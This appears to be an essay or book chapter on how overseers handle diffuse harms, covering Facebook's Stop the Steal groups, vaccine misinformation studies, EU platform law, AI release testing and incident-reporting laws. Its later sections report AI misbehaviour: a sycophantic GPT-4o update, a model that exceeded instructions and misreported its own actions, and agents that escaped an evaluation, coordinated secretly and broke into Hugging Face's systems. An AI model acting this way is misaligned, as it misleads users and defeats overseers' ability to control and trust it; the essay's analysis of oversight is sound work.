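On the night of the US presidential election in November 2020, the pro-Trump activist Kylie Jane Kremer created a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which promoted the false claim that Donald Trump's opponents were stealing the election. Facebook's staff noticed the group because its comments contained a lot of hate speech and incitement. The company removed it on 5 November, when it had more than 360,000 members. Many of them joined similar groups. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that 66 Stop the Steal groups were still active on 8 January, two days after the attack on the Capitol.

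An internal Facebook task force posted a report on what had gone wrong to the staff message board in March 2021, and BuzzFeed News published it the following month. The task force called the company's enforcement "piecemeal". Staff could remove a group or page only when its own violations passed a threshold, and they could do little about individual posts and comments, most of which broke no rule. Facebook also classified Stop the Steal differently from a later slogan, Storm the Capitol, which made it hard to count strikes against people who promoted both.

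Facebook had the data to see a pattern across the groups. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all groups about politics and social issues. Facebook also applied its fact-checks unevenly. The Carter Center found warning labels on only four of the 20 most shared links about voter fraud from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Other links without labels referred to similar claims that fact-checkers had debunked.

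Facebook had rules against coordinated campaigns, but it had written them for fake accounts, such as those of Russian trolls posing as Americans. Most administrators of Stop the Steal groups were real people using their own accounts. The task force found that the company had little policy on what it called "coordinated authentic harm", where each person's speech may be acceptable but the movement as a whole does damage.

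### What the network analysis found

The task force then studied the connections between users. It found that 67% of the people who joined Stop the Steal groups did so through an invitation, and that 0.3% of inviters had sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. When Facebook removed a group, these users could quickly fill a replacement.

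The staff also identified the 6,450 users who posted most about a stolen election and found that 4,025 of them had messaged one another or interacted with one another's posts. They added people around these users who wrote in similar terms and called this group an "information corridor". Its members posted 31% more violence and incitement than the wider community around them. Members connected to many others in the corridor posted 98% more.

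This is good evidence that the groups formed one movement, but weaker evidence that the network itself spread violent talk. Staff had selected people for their heavy use of election-fraud language, and those people may have been angrier to begin with. The published text also doesn't compare Stop the Steal with a fast-growing peaceful movement, which might have had equally energetic recruiters. The task force acknowledged that democratic and human rights movements use the same techniques, and that 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. An overseer who treated rapid growth as a violation would catch many harmless movements.

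In November 2020, some staff remembered Pantsuit Nation, a huge group of Hillary Clinton's supporters that had grown just as suddenly in 2016. They couldn't tell whether Stop the Steal was an organised attempt to discredit the election or the free expression of people who were frightened and confused. Their first investigation found no clear sign of coordination. Reviewers also had far more reports of possible misinformation than they could handle.

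Still, according to Michigan Public, Facebook staff had identified private political groups as a high risk in February 2020, and researchers warned in August that "mass inviters" were making toxic groups grow very fast. The company limited each person to 100 invitations a day and later added an hourly limit for certain new groups, but the groups still grew substantially.

Of the four explanations for an overseer's neglect, the one that best fits Facebook is that its moderators were not permitted to act. But unlike OSHA or a court, Facebook writes most of its own rules and could have changed them within days. Former employees say it resisted changes that would have slowed its growth. Facebook denied any responsibility for the attack, blaming the attackers and those who encouraged them, and said the internal report was one team's work and not definitive.

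Some of the available remedies didn't require judging any post. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone through a chain of people they may not know, would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and halve the number of photos containing it. Facebook limited these reshares briefly but declined to do so permanently, because the measure suppresses harmless posts just as much. That is a real drawback, but people could still have posted whatever they liked, and their friends would still have seen it.

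The task force had more success with the Patriot Party, a rival movement that grew alongside Stop the Steal. Staff restricted groups that many people joined immediately after losing another group, and the Patriot Party never became as large. Even so, the task force suspected that removing Stop the Steal had helped the Patriot Party through displacement. Among the groups that Facebook acted against, only 1.1% of Stop the Steal members joined a Patriot Party group.

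### Vaccine stories and total harm

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study in *Science* of which Facebook links had done most to discourage Americans from getting COVID-19 vaccines in the first three months of 2021. They measured total harm much as it is defined here, by multiplying persuasion by exposure.

The researchers began with two experiments, which VaccineNation describes in detail. In the first, 8,603 people said how willing they were to be vaccinated, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false items that fact-checkers had debunked, and answered again. A false item reduced their willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's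 effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for your health. Once the researchers took that into account, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

The researchers then used language-processing software and ratings from ordinary people to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links, and weighted each prediction by the link's views. The links had 2.7 billion views in total, and those that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million, or 0.3%.

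According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the flagged links reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. For the 233 million American users, treating each person's intention as a probability, that comes to:

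- 233 million × 0.05% = about 117,000 fewer people intending to be vaccinated
- 233 million × 2.28% = about 5.3 million fewer

The researchers themselves roughly estimated that 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content. Their estimate is lower because not everyone who intends to get a vaccine does so.

The gap comes almost entirely from exposure. The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after his vaccination. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that it had 54.9 million views, about one for every four American users. The headline would have done as much damage as all the flagged links together if each view had reduced vaccination intentions by 0.21 points, a seventh of the average effect of the debunked items in the first experiment.

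### How far to trust the 46-fold gap

The total is much less certain than the ratio. People in the experiments answered straight after reading a headline, whereas people on Facebook scroll past many headlines and forget most of what they read. If the real effect is a third as large for both kinds of link, the loss of 3 million vaccinations falls to 1 million, but the ratio doesn't change.

Repetition could reduce the ratio, because the tenth worrying story a person sees probably matters less than the first, and people saw far more unflagged stories than flagged ones. But even if nine in ten views of unflagged stories had no effect, those stories would still have done more than four times as much harm as the flagged links. VaccineNation calls the estimate a lower bound because the data exclude photos, videos and posts without a link, though including them could raise the total for either flagged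 or unflagged content.

The study doesn't show that fact-checking was wasted effort, because the 0.05-point figure measures the harm that remained while Facebook was removing false vaccine claims and showing flagged links to fewer people. Facebook announced in December 2020 that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and extended the policy to all vaccines the following February (Broniatowski et al., 2023). With the same effect per view, flagged links would have needed about 400 million views, or 15% of the total, to match the unflagged stories. All the low-credibility websites in the data received only 5.1%. Moderation would have had to prevent a very large number of views to explain the whole gap, so the unflagged stories were probably the larger problem even before Facebook acted.

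It is much harder to say what Facebook should have done about them. The *Tribune* story was true, and its text said nobody yet knew why the doctor had died. True stories about deaths after vaccination can also be useful warnings. In April 2021 US health agencies paused the use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women developed rare blood clots. A platform that had hidden such reports that winter would have suppressed the kind of signal that drug regulators depend on.

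Allen and Rand, in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, criticise platforms for often exempting politicians from fact-checks and giving low priority to checks on mainstream news, even though these sources have the largest audiences. They suggest letting users add context to misleading posts, and ranking posts by quality instead of by how much people react to them. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives an example where added context would have helped. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was a true report of military ballots found in the rubbish, mostly votes for Trump, but its headline didn't mention that there were only nine.

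Checking the most viewed posts first seems sensible for any platform, because it needs no new rule and focuses reviewers' time on the posts where a mistake or omission affects the most people.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Allen and colleagues inferred the effect of exposure from short surveys. A more direct test is to change what people see for months and measure whether their opinions change. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics do this during the 2020 US election, and on the whole the experiments changed people's opinions very little.

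*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December. For half of the users, the researchers reduced the share of posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own political leaning from 53.7% to 36.2%. These users also saw less uncivil content, but there was no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

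Other experiments had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes one that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks. The experiment involved 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Another paper on the list compiled by Tech Policy Press found that reshared posts increased the amount of political news people saw but did not detectably change their beliefs. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* connects such findings to a long line of communication research that found only small media effects.

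These results are some evidence against the assumption that a bad feed gradually corrupts its readers, but they are compatible with those of the vaccine study. If vaccination intentions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 35 points (an invented but plausible figure), a drop of 2.28 points is 0.07 standard deviations. That is well inside the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not confidently rule out across all eight of their outcomes. An effect that size would be very hard to detect in an experiment but could still matter across 233 million people.

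The change in exposure to misinformation was also modest. Users in the altered group saw 0.62 fewer posts a day from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, or about 56 fewer over three months. Most had already been on Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture effects that accumulate over years. An experiment that changes only some people's feeds also cannot show what would happen if everyone's changed, since politicians and publishers might then behave differently. And overseers can learn little from an average about a few hundred organisers like those who built Stop the Steal.

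### The dispute over the 2020 experiments

In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People with the newest-first feed hardly changed their political attitudes, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which seemed to suggest that Facebook's algorithm reduced misinformation.

At the time, Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to reduce false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that these changes had lowered the amount of misinformation in the feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists changes to the feed's algorithm on 9, 12, 20 and 21 October 2020 alone. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the newest-first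 feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, Courthouse News reports. Meta funded the study by Guess and colleagues and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to UCD, one critic's university, though Meta had no right to approve the paper before publication.

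The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding that attitudes barely changed less, because the two groups still had very different feeds. It also strengthens the case that Facebook can reduce exposure without finding and removing each false post. Outside overseers should require a dated log of every change to the system during a test.

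### The EU's duty to assess systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to consider the combined effects of their services as well as individual posts. Under Article 34, each platform must assess the serious risks that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it. It must do this at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing the interface or the recommendation system. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

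Like the Clean Air Act, the law sets a timetable, so a platform can't put off the question indefinitely. But it has no numerical limit comparable to the 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Each company decides how serious its own risks are, an auditor it hires reviews its compliance, and the Commission has to argue about whether the company's measures were good enough.

The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. In a typical report, the company rates the likelihood and severity of each risk before and after its safeguards, then describes the safeguards at length. Civil society groups that reviewed the reports complained that they focused on what users post and neglected the design of the service. For example, the reports can show how many posts a company removed, but they seldom show whether autoplay keeps teenagers awake.

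Platforms could measure the effects of cumulative exposure. They routinely switch features on or off for a random sample of users to see how the change affects advertising revenue, and could measure effects on sleep or distress in the same way. Simpler tests can also be informative. In 2019 a Facebook employee created an account for a fictional conservative mother called Carol Smith and followed mainstream conservative pages. Within two days Facebook was recommending more partisan groups to the account, and within a week it recommended a page that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. A single account can't show how common this progression is, but running a few thousand such accounts every month could show whether it was becoming more common.

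The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue verification badges, a deficient public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. These violations had little to do with cumulative harm, and an official could check each one by looking at the site or trying to use it.

The Commission had already used Article 34 to get a product changed without imposing a fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission didn't have to show that anyone had become addicted, because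 the missing assessment was itself a violation. Legislators can make slow harms easier to police by requiring companies to assess the risks, although a company can meet that requirement with a poor assessment.

### Cases about addictive design

In February 2026 the Commission took on a harder problem, the cumulative effect of a service in which every video might be harmless. It reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the finding and has a chance to respond before any decision.

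US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for children and their families argued that the products themselves were defective. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The companies said they would appeal. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child safety on its platforms.

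The Los Angeles trial made a diffuse harm easier to judge by focusing on one person. The jury could hear the woman's history and decide whether the products had been a substantial factor in her illness, even though Meta blamed other difficulties in her life. Thousands of similar claims are pending, so a few such verdicts could change how companies design their products. But a regulator can't learn from those verdicts how many other users have been harmed, or whether removing a feature would help most of them.

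Estimates for whole populations are much less dramatic. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combined a French experiment with earlier studies in which people deactivated their accounts. On average, leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, a small but detectable gain. That average could hide severe harm to a minority, and studies of adults who quit Facebook for a few weeks are weak evidence about the effects of growing up on Instagram. A regulator would need experiments that test particular features on the age groups most at risk.

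### Meta's decision to rely more on user reports

In January 2025 Meta moved its moderation in the opposite direction from the one EU law encouraged. It had been using automated systems to look for violations of all its policies, but announced that it would now focus them on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for someone to report a post. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write and rate.

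Meta replaced active monitoring with complaint-driven oversight for a large class of ordinary violations, mainly because it was removing too much by mistake. It had been removing millions of items a day and thought that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Wrongful removals are also a diffuse harm, since each one is a small annoyance and few people have the patience to appeal.

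Meta's early figures suggest a trade-off between reducing mistaken removals and limiting harmful content. It reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The rise in bullying is about one extra view in 10,000. Nyhan and colleagues' control group saw 267 posts a day, so a user who saw that many would see one more bullying post every five or six weeks. If all of Facebook's roughly 2 billion daily users saw that many posts, bullying would get more than 50 million additional views a day.

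The figures don't show how much harm each extra view does, so we can't tell whether the increase is worse than the mistakes Meta avoided. Meta deserves some credit for being able to estimate the increase, which it does by checking a random sample of what people view. It kept this active monitoring even as it cut back on enforcement. But the estimate counts only content that breaks a rule, so it would have left out the *Tribune* headline, which was seen 54.9 million times.

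User reports are reasonably good at finding insults, because the target usually notices. They work badly in groups that everyone has chosen to join. In a private Stop the Steal group, the people who could see the posts mostly agreed with them, so they had little reason to report them. Meta's change removed some of the automated checks that could have flagged unreported posts in groups like that.

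Community Notes could address the accurate but misleading posts that fact-checkers mostly left alone, which is why Allen and Rand had recommended that kind of system. A note normally appears only after people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This requirement guards against partisan abuse but delays notes, and a headline can collect most of its views within a day or two. Meta could test whether notes arrive soon enough by counting each post's views before and after its note appears.

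## Judging AI evaluation: what is tested and what stops a release

AI developers can stop a harmful product before the public uses it, which moderators and election observers can rarely do. This is possible only if somebody has found a way to measure the harm, the developer uses it, and a bad result can delay the launch. A *release-blocking test* is an evaluation that an AI model must pass to be released. Researchers can measure many harms for which no such test exists, so a long list of published evaluations is little evidence of how tightly a company controls its products.

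### What the available measures look at

The review *Measuring What Matters* collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers. Each is a proposed way to check whether an AI system respects an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy. Of these, 57.3% assess the model itself, 42.6% its outputs, and 25.4% how people interact with those outputs. Some measures fall into more than one group, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

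A measure of the model might test whether the model associates certain jobs with men. A measure of its outputs might count the offensive sentences. A measure of interaction might record how often people accept the model's suggestions or how far its advice changes their decisions.

A quarter of the measures involve users, which is a respectable share, but most measures, including these, describe a single moment. The review found no papers that discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring, apart from a few that tracked energy use or carbon emissions. It also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users later experienced.

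The review classed 205 measures as concerning harm to society at large. All dealt with the environment or with people's poor understanding of AI systems. None dealt with culture, the economy or politics, so a regulator would have found no ready-made measure of whether chatbots were swaying an election.

Only 26.9% of the measures came with a stated criterion for a bad result. One of the few familiar examples is a rule of thumb from employment law, under which a selection process is suspect if it picks a disadvantaged group at less than 80% of the rate of the most advantaged group. The 80% figure is debatable, but a test with no threshold can't block a release because no result counts as a failure.

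The review includes only papers collected up to February 2024, so much of it concerns older systems that score loan applicants or recommend music. It also covers measures that researchers proposed, which may differ a lot from the ones companies use.

### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at what developers publish. They read 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They checked each for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They then scored the detail on each subject from 0 to 3:

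- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for bias
- 2: a concrete result, with little about how the developer obtained it
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the real gap is probably smaller because the researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects. An outsider who never tested for privacy would not appear in that search, while a developer who never tested for it would score 0. The 0.77 is also uncertain because the paper gives the same figure as the average for academic developers, the highest-scoring sector, and only 0.56 for companies. The scores also describe how fully somebody reported a test, so a detailed report of a useless test would still get a 3.

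Sensitive content was the most consistently reported subject overall. The researchers interviewed ten people at organisations that build models, and one said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other subjects, which are "fairly nebulous". A reviewer can point to an offensive paragraph and name the rule it breaks. Another interviewee said that companies worry about their reputations and already include toxic output in their risk management, whereas bias and unequal performance are less likely to embarrass them.

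Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation. Electricity use is a diffuse harm, but it is far easier to measure than a chatbot's effect on friendships. Yet the average score for environmental cost was 2.25 for the study's four models released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Some developers had reported it well and then stopped. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that evaluations are often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics, or regulators require them.

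The averages for four large developers also vary more than technical difficulty would suggest:

| Developer | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental cost | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Meta's score for environmental cost shows that a large company can report it in detail. Of the four diagnoses for an overseer's neglect, "not rewarded" fits this case best, and a better method of measuring emissions would not fix the neglect. But ten interviews are weak evidence of how common the problem is, and developers outside Europe and North America seldom agreed to take part.

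The study leaves out effects on society, such as loss of trust, inequality and the concentration of power, because those depend on how people use a model. It also leaves out joint evaluations with the UK's AI Security Institute and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research, which test for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It therefore can't show whether developers put more effort into preventing catastrophes than gradual harm. It does suggest that developers give more attention to harms that are easier to identify, even within a list that already excludes the most diffuse ones.

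### How a flattering model passed its review

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model much more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

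The company's account describes each stage of the review that the update had passed:

| Stage | What it checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent time with it | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide | None of them tracked sycophancy |
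| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

The tests that could block a release were safety tests, and most of them checked whether a malicious user could do harm with the model. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track its progress than to stop a launch. This system had no clear place for harms to users who had asked for nothing improper.

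OpenAI then relied on the encouraging numbers despite the unease of a few testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A larger user trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company therefore relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to test it.

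OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem. A reviewer who approves changes one at a time can miss their combined effect, much as a moderator can miss the combined effect of many permissible posts.

OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had made that research part of the release process. These details come from the company's own account, published a week after the rollout. The account is unusually frank, but outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected.

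The sycophantic update was also easier to notice than most gradual harms would be. It arrived within two days, so users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. They could not have made that comparison if the same change had come in twenty small steps over a year. OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem, but its account contains no estimate of how many people the model had harmed, or how badly.

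### What can stop a release now

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said indirect measures or testers' judgement could justify blocking one even when user trials looked good. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

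The emotional reliance test is a real improvement on having none, but it can miss gradual harm because it looks for individual violations. In an addendum to the safety report for GPT-5, OpenAI explains that another AI model grades each response on whether it contains material that company policy disallows. A response that told a lonely user to give up on their friends would presumably fail, but the slow influence that Li and colleagues imagined could still pass, since every reply is within the rules.

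In later work on how ChatGPT can use context from earlier in a sensitive conversation, or from previous ones, OpenAI describes recognising risk that "only becomes clear over time" as a long-term challenge. So far that work covers self-harm and harm to others, where a slow build-up is likely to end in a visible event. Anthropic has also begun to look for gradual effects by studying real conversations with its model Claude.

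By September 2026, the blocking tests had expanded to cover the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model does what its developers and users intend. A model has to pass this evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use it. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in its predecessor. Showing a diffuse harm requires this kind of comparison of rates between versions, and OpenAI clearly knows how to produce one.

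The overview mainly covers hacking, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, misaligned behaviour, monitoring, and responses to dangerous requests. Sycophancy and emotional reliance don't appear. The overview summarises a much longer safety report, so their absence is better evidence of what OpenAI prioritised than of what it tested.

Later that month an alignment problem did stop a release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan for an October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's head of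 safety systems, Saachi Jain, says that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

In spring 2025 OpenAI mostly just tracked deception, but 17 months later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave false accounts of its own actions. A company can evidently add to the list of things that block a release, even at considerable commercial cost. But a model that exceeds its instructions does something specific that a tester can find in a log and check against the instruction it broke. None of the published reasons for holding back the model concerned a gradual effect on the people who would have used it.

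### How the law defines an incident

Developers can decide for themselves what blocks a release, but new laws have started to specify what developers must report. These laws mostly require companies to report incidents, so a harm that never takes the form of an incident may go unreported.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four situations:

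- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

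Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

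Suppose an AI assistant's bad advice contributed to one serious injury in each of 5,000 unrelated households. The total would be about a hundred times the Act's threshold, but each incident would have injured only one person. A lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty assistant was itself the incident, but that would not help, because bad advice is not on the Act's list of conduct.

New York's legislature worded its RAISE Act differently. The version it passed in June 2025 required developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covered known cases of critical harm and certain warning signs, such as a model acting on its own initiative, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The definition didn't limit the harm to a single incident, so in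 principle injuries could have accumulated. But the harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it, and most gradual harm involves neither. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline.

The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of several outcomes, including a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One victim is enough, and the word "indirectly" allows for harms with several causes. But someone must still connect a malfunction to an outcome before reporting it, and a model that makes millions of people slightly more dependent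 may not be malfunctioning.

Another part of the same Act explicitly recognises gradual harm. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The preamble says this includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". Preambles help courts interpret EU laws but don't create obligations by themselves. The ban is also narrower than that phrase suggests. If a model trained on users' ratings learned to flatter users, the company that trained it would surely dispute that its techniques were purposefully manipulative.

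EU law therefore prohibits some harm that builds up slowly, but its reporting duty applies only after an incident. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, partly closes this gap. Companies that sign it must assess their most advanced models for four risks, whether or not an incident has occurred. One of these risks is harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

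Incident reports are practical because a company can tell when it must file one. A gradual effect has no date on which a 15-day deadline could start. The natural alternative is to require companies to publish a figure on a fixed schedule. Another California law, SB 243, takes this approach for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Starting in July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must do so even in years without a scandal, but the law does not require them to publish the number of users alongside the count.

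### Why incident databases can't give a rate

Incident databases have the same weakness. They collect reports of AI going wrong, mostly from the news. Using one of the best-known databases, Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But between late 2023 and late 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to about 300 million. If overall AI use also tripled, incidents per user fell by nearly half.

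To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an overseer has to divide it by a *denominator*, the number of people or uses that could have produced an incident. Air safety regulators know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accidents per million departures. AI companies rarely publish comparable figures, such as how many conversations users have with their products about medicine or suicide.

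Ranking AI assistants by incidents per user can reverse the order given by total incidents. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for an assistant with 400 million users and 10 for an assistant with 20 million. The first has four times as many incidents, but it has one per 10 million users, while the second has five.

Even this comparison assumes that journalists are equally likely to hear about incidents at both companies. If they follow the larger company more closely, the smaller one's true rate could be higher still. Counts over time have the same flaw, since a newsroom that hires an AI reporter will find more AI incidents.

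The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that mostly represents rich countries, uses software to identify AI incidents and hazards in news stories. One entry in its database, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), concerns a decision to halt development of a model that might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws. The entry's explanation of why this qualifies begins with the article's explicit mention of an AI system. Recording such a hazard before it hurts anyone is useful, but if a chatbot made a million people slightly lonelier, the software might have no article to find.

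Databases are useful for showing that something can happen and that separate reports, like those about the Grok deepfakes, have a common cause. A reviewer makes a mistake by treating a database as a survey and concluding that the harms with the most entries are the most common.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 had joined the attack.

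OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it increased monitoring of its agents and better isolated its test environments. NPR reports that in September the company again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026).

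Within about four months, a highly visible violation had led to two pauses in training, an outside investigation and a lawsuit. SB 53's reporting duty may have contributed little to this. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the break-in, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. That leaves the Act's provision on deceiving the developer, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers agents that secretly coordinated during a test. New York's original wording, which referred to models acting on their own initiative, would have fitted the case better. A reporting law focused too narrowly on catastrophe can fail to cover gradual harm and most warnings of catastrophe.

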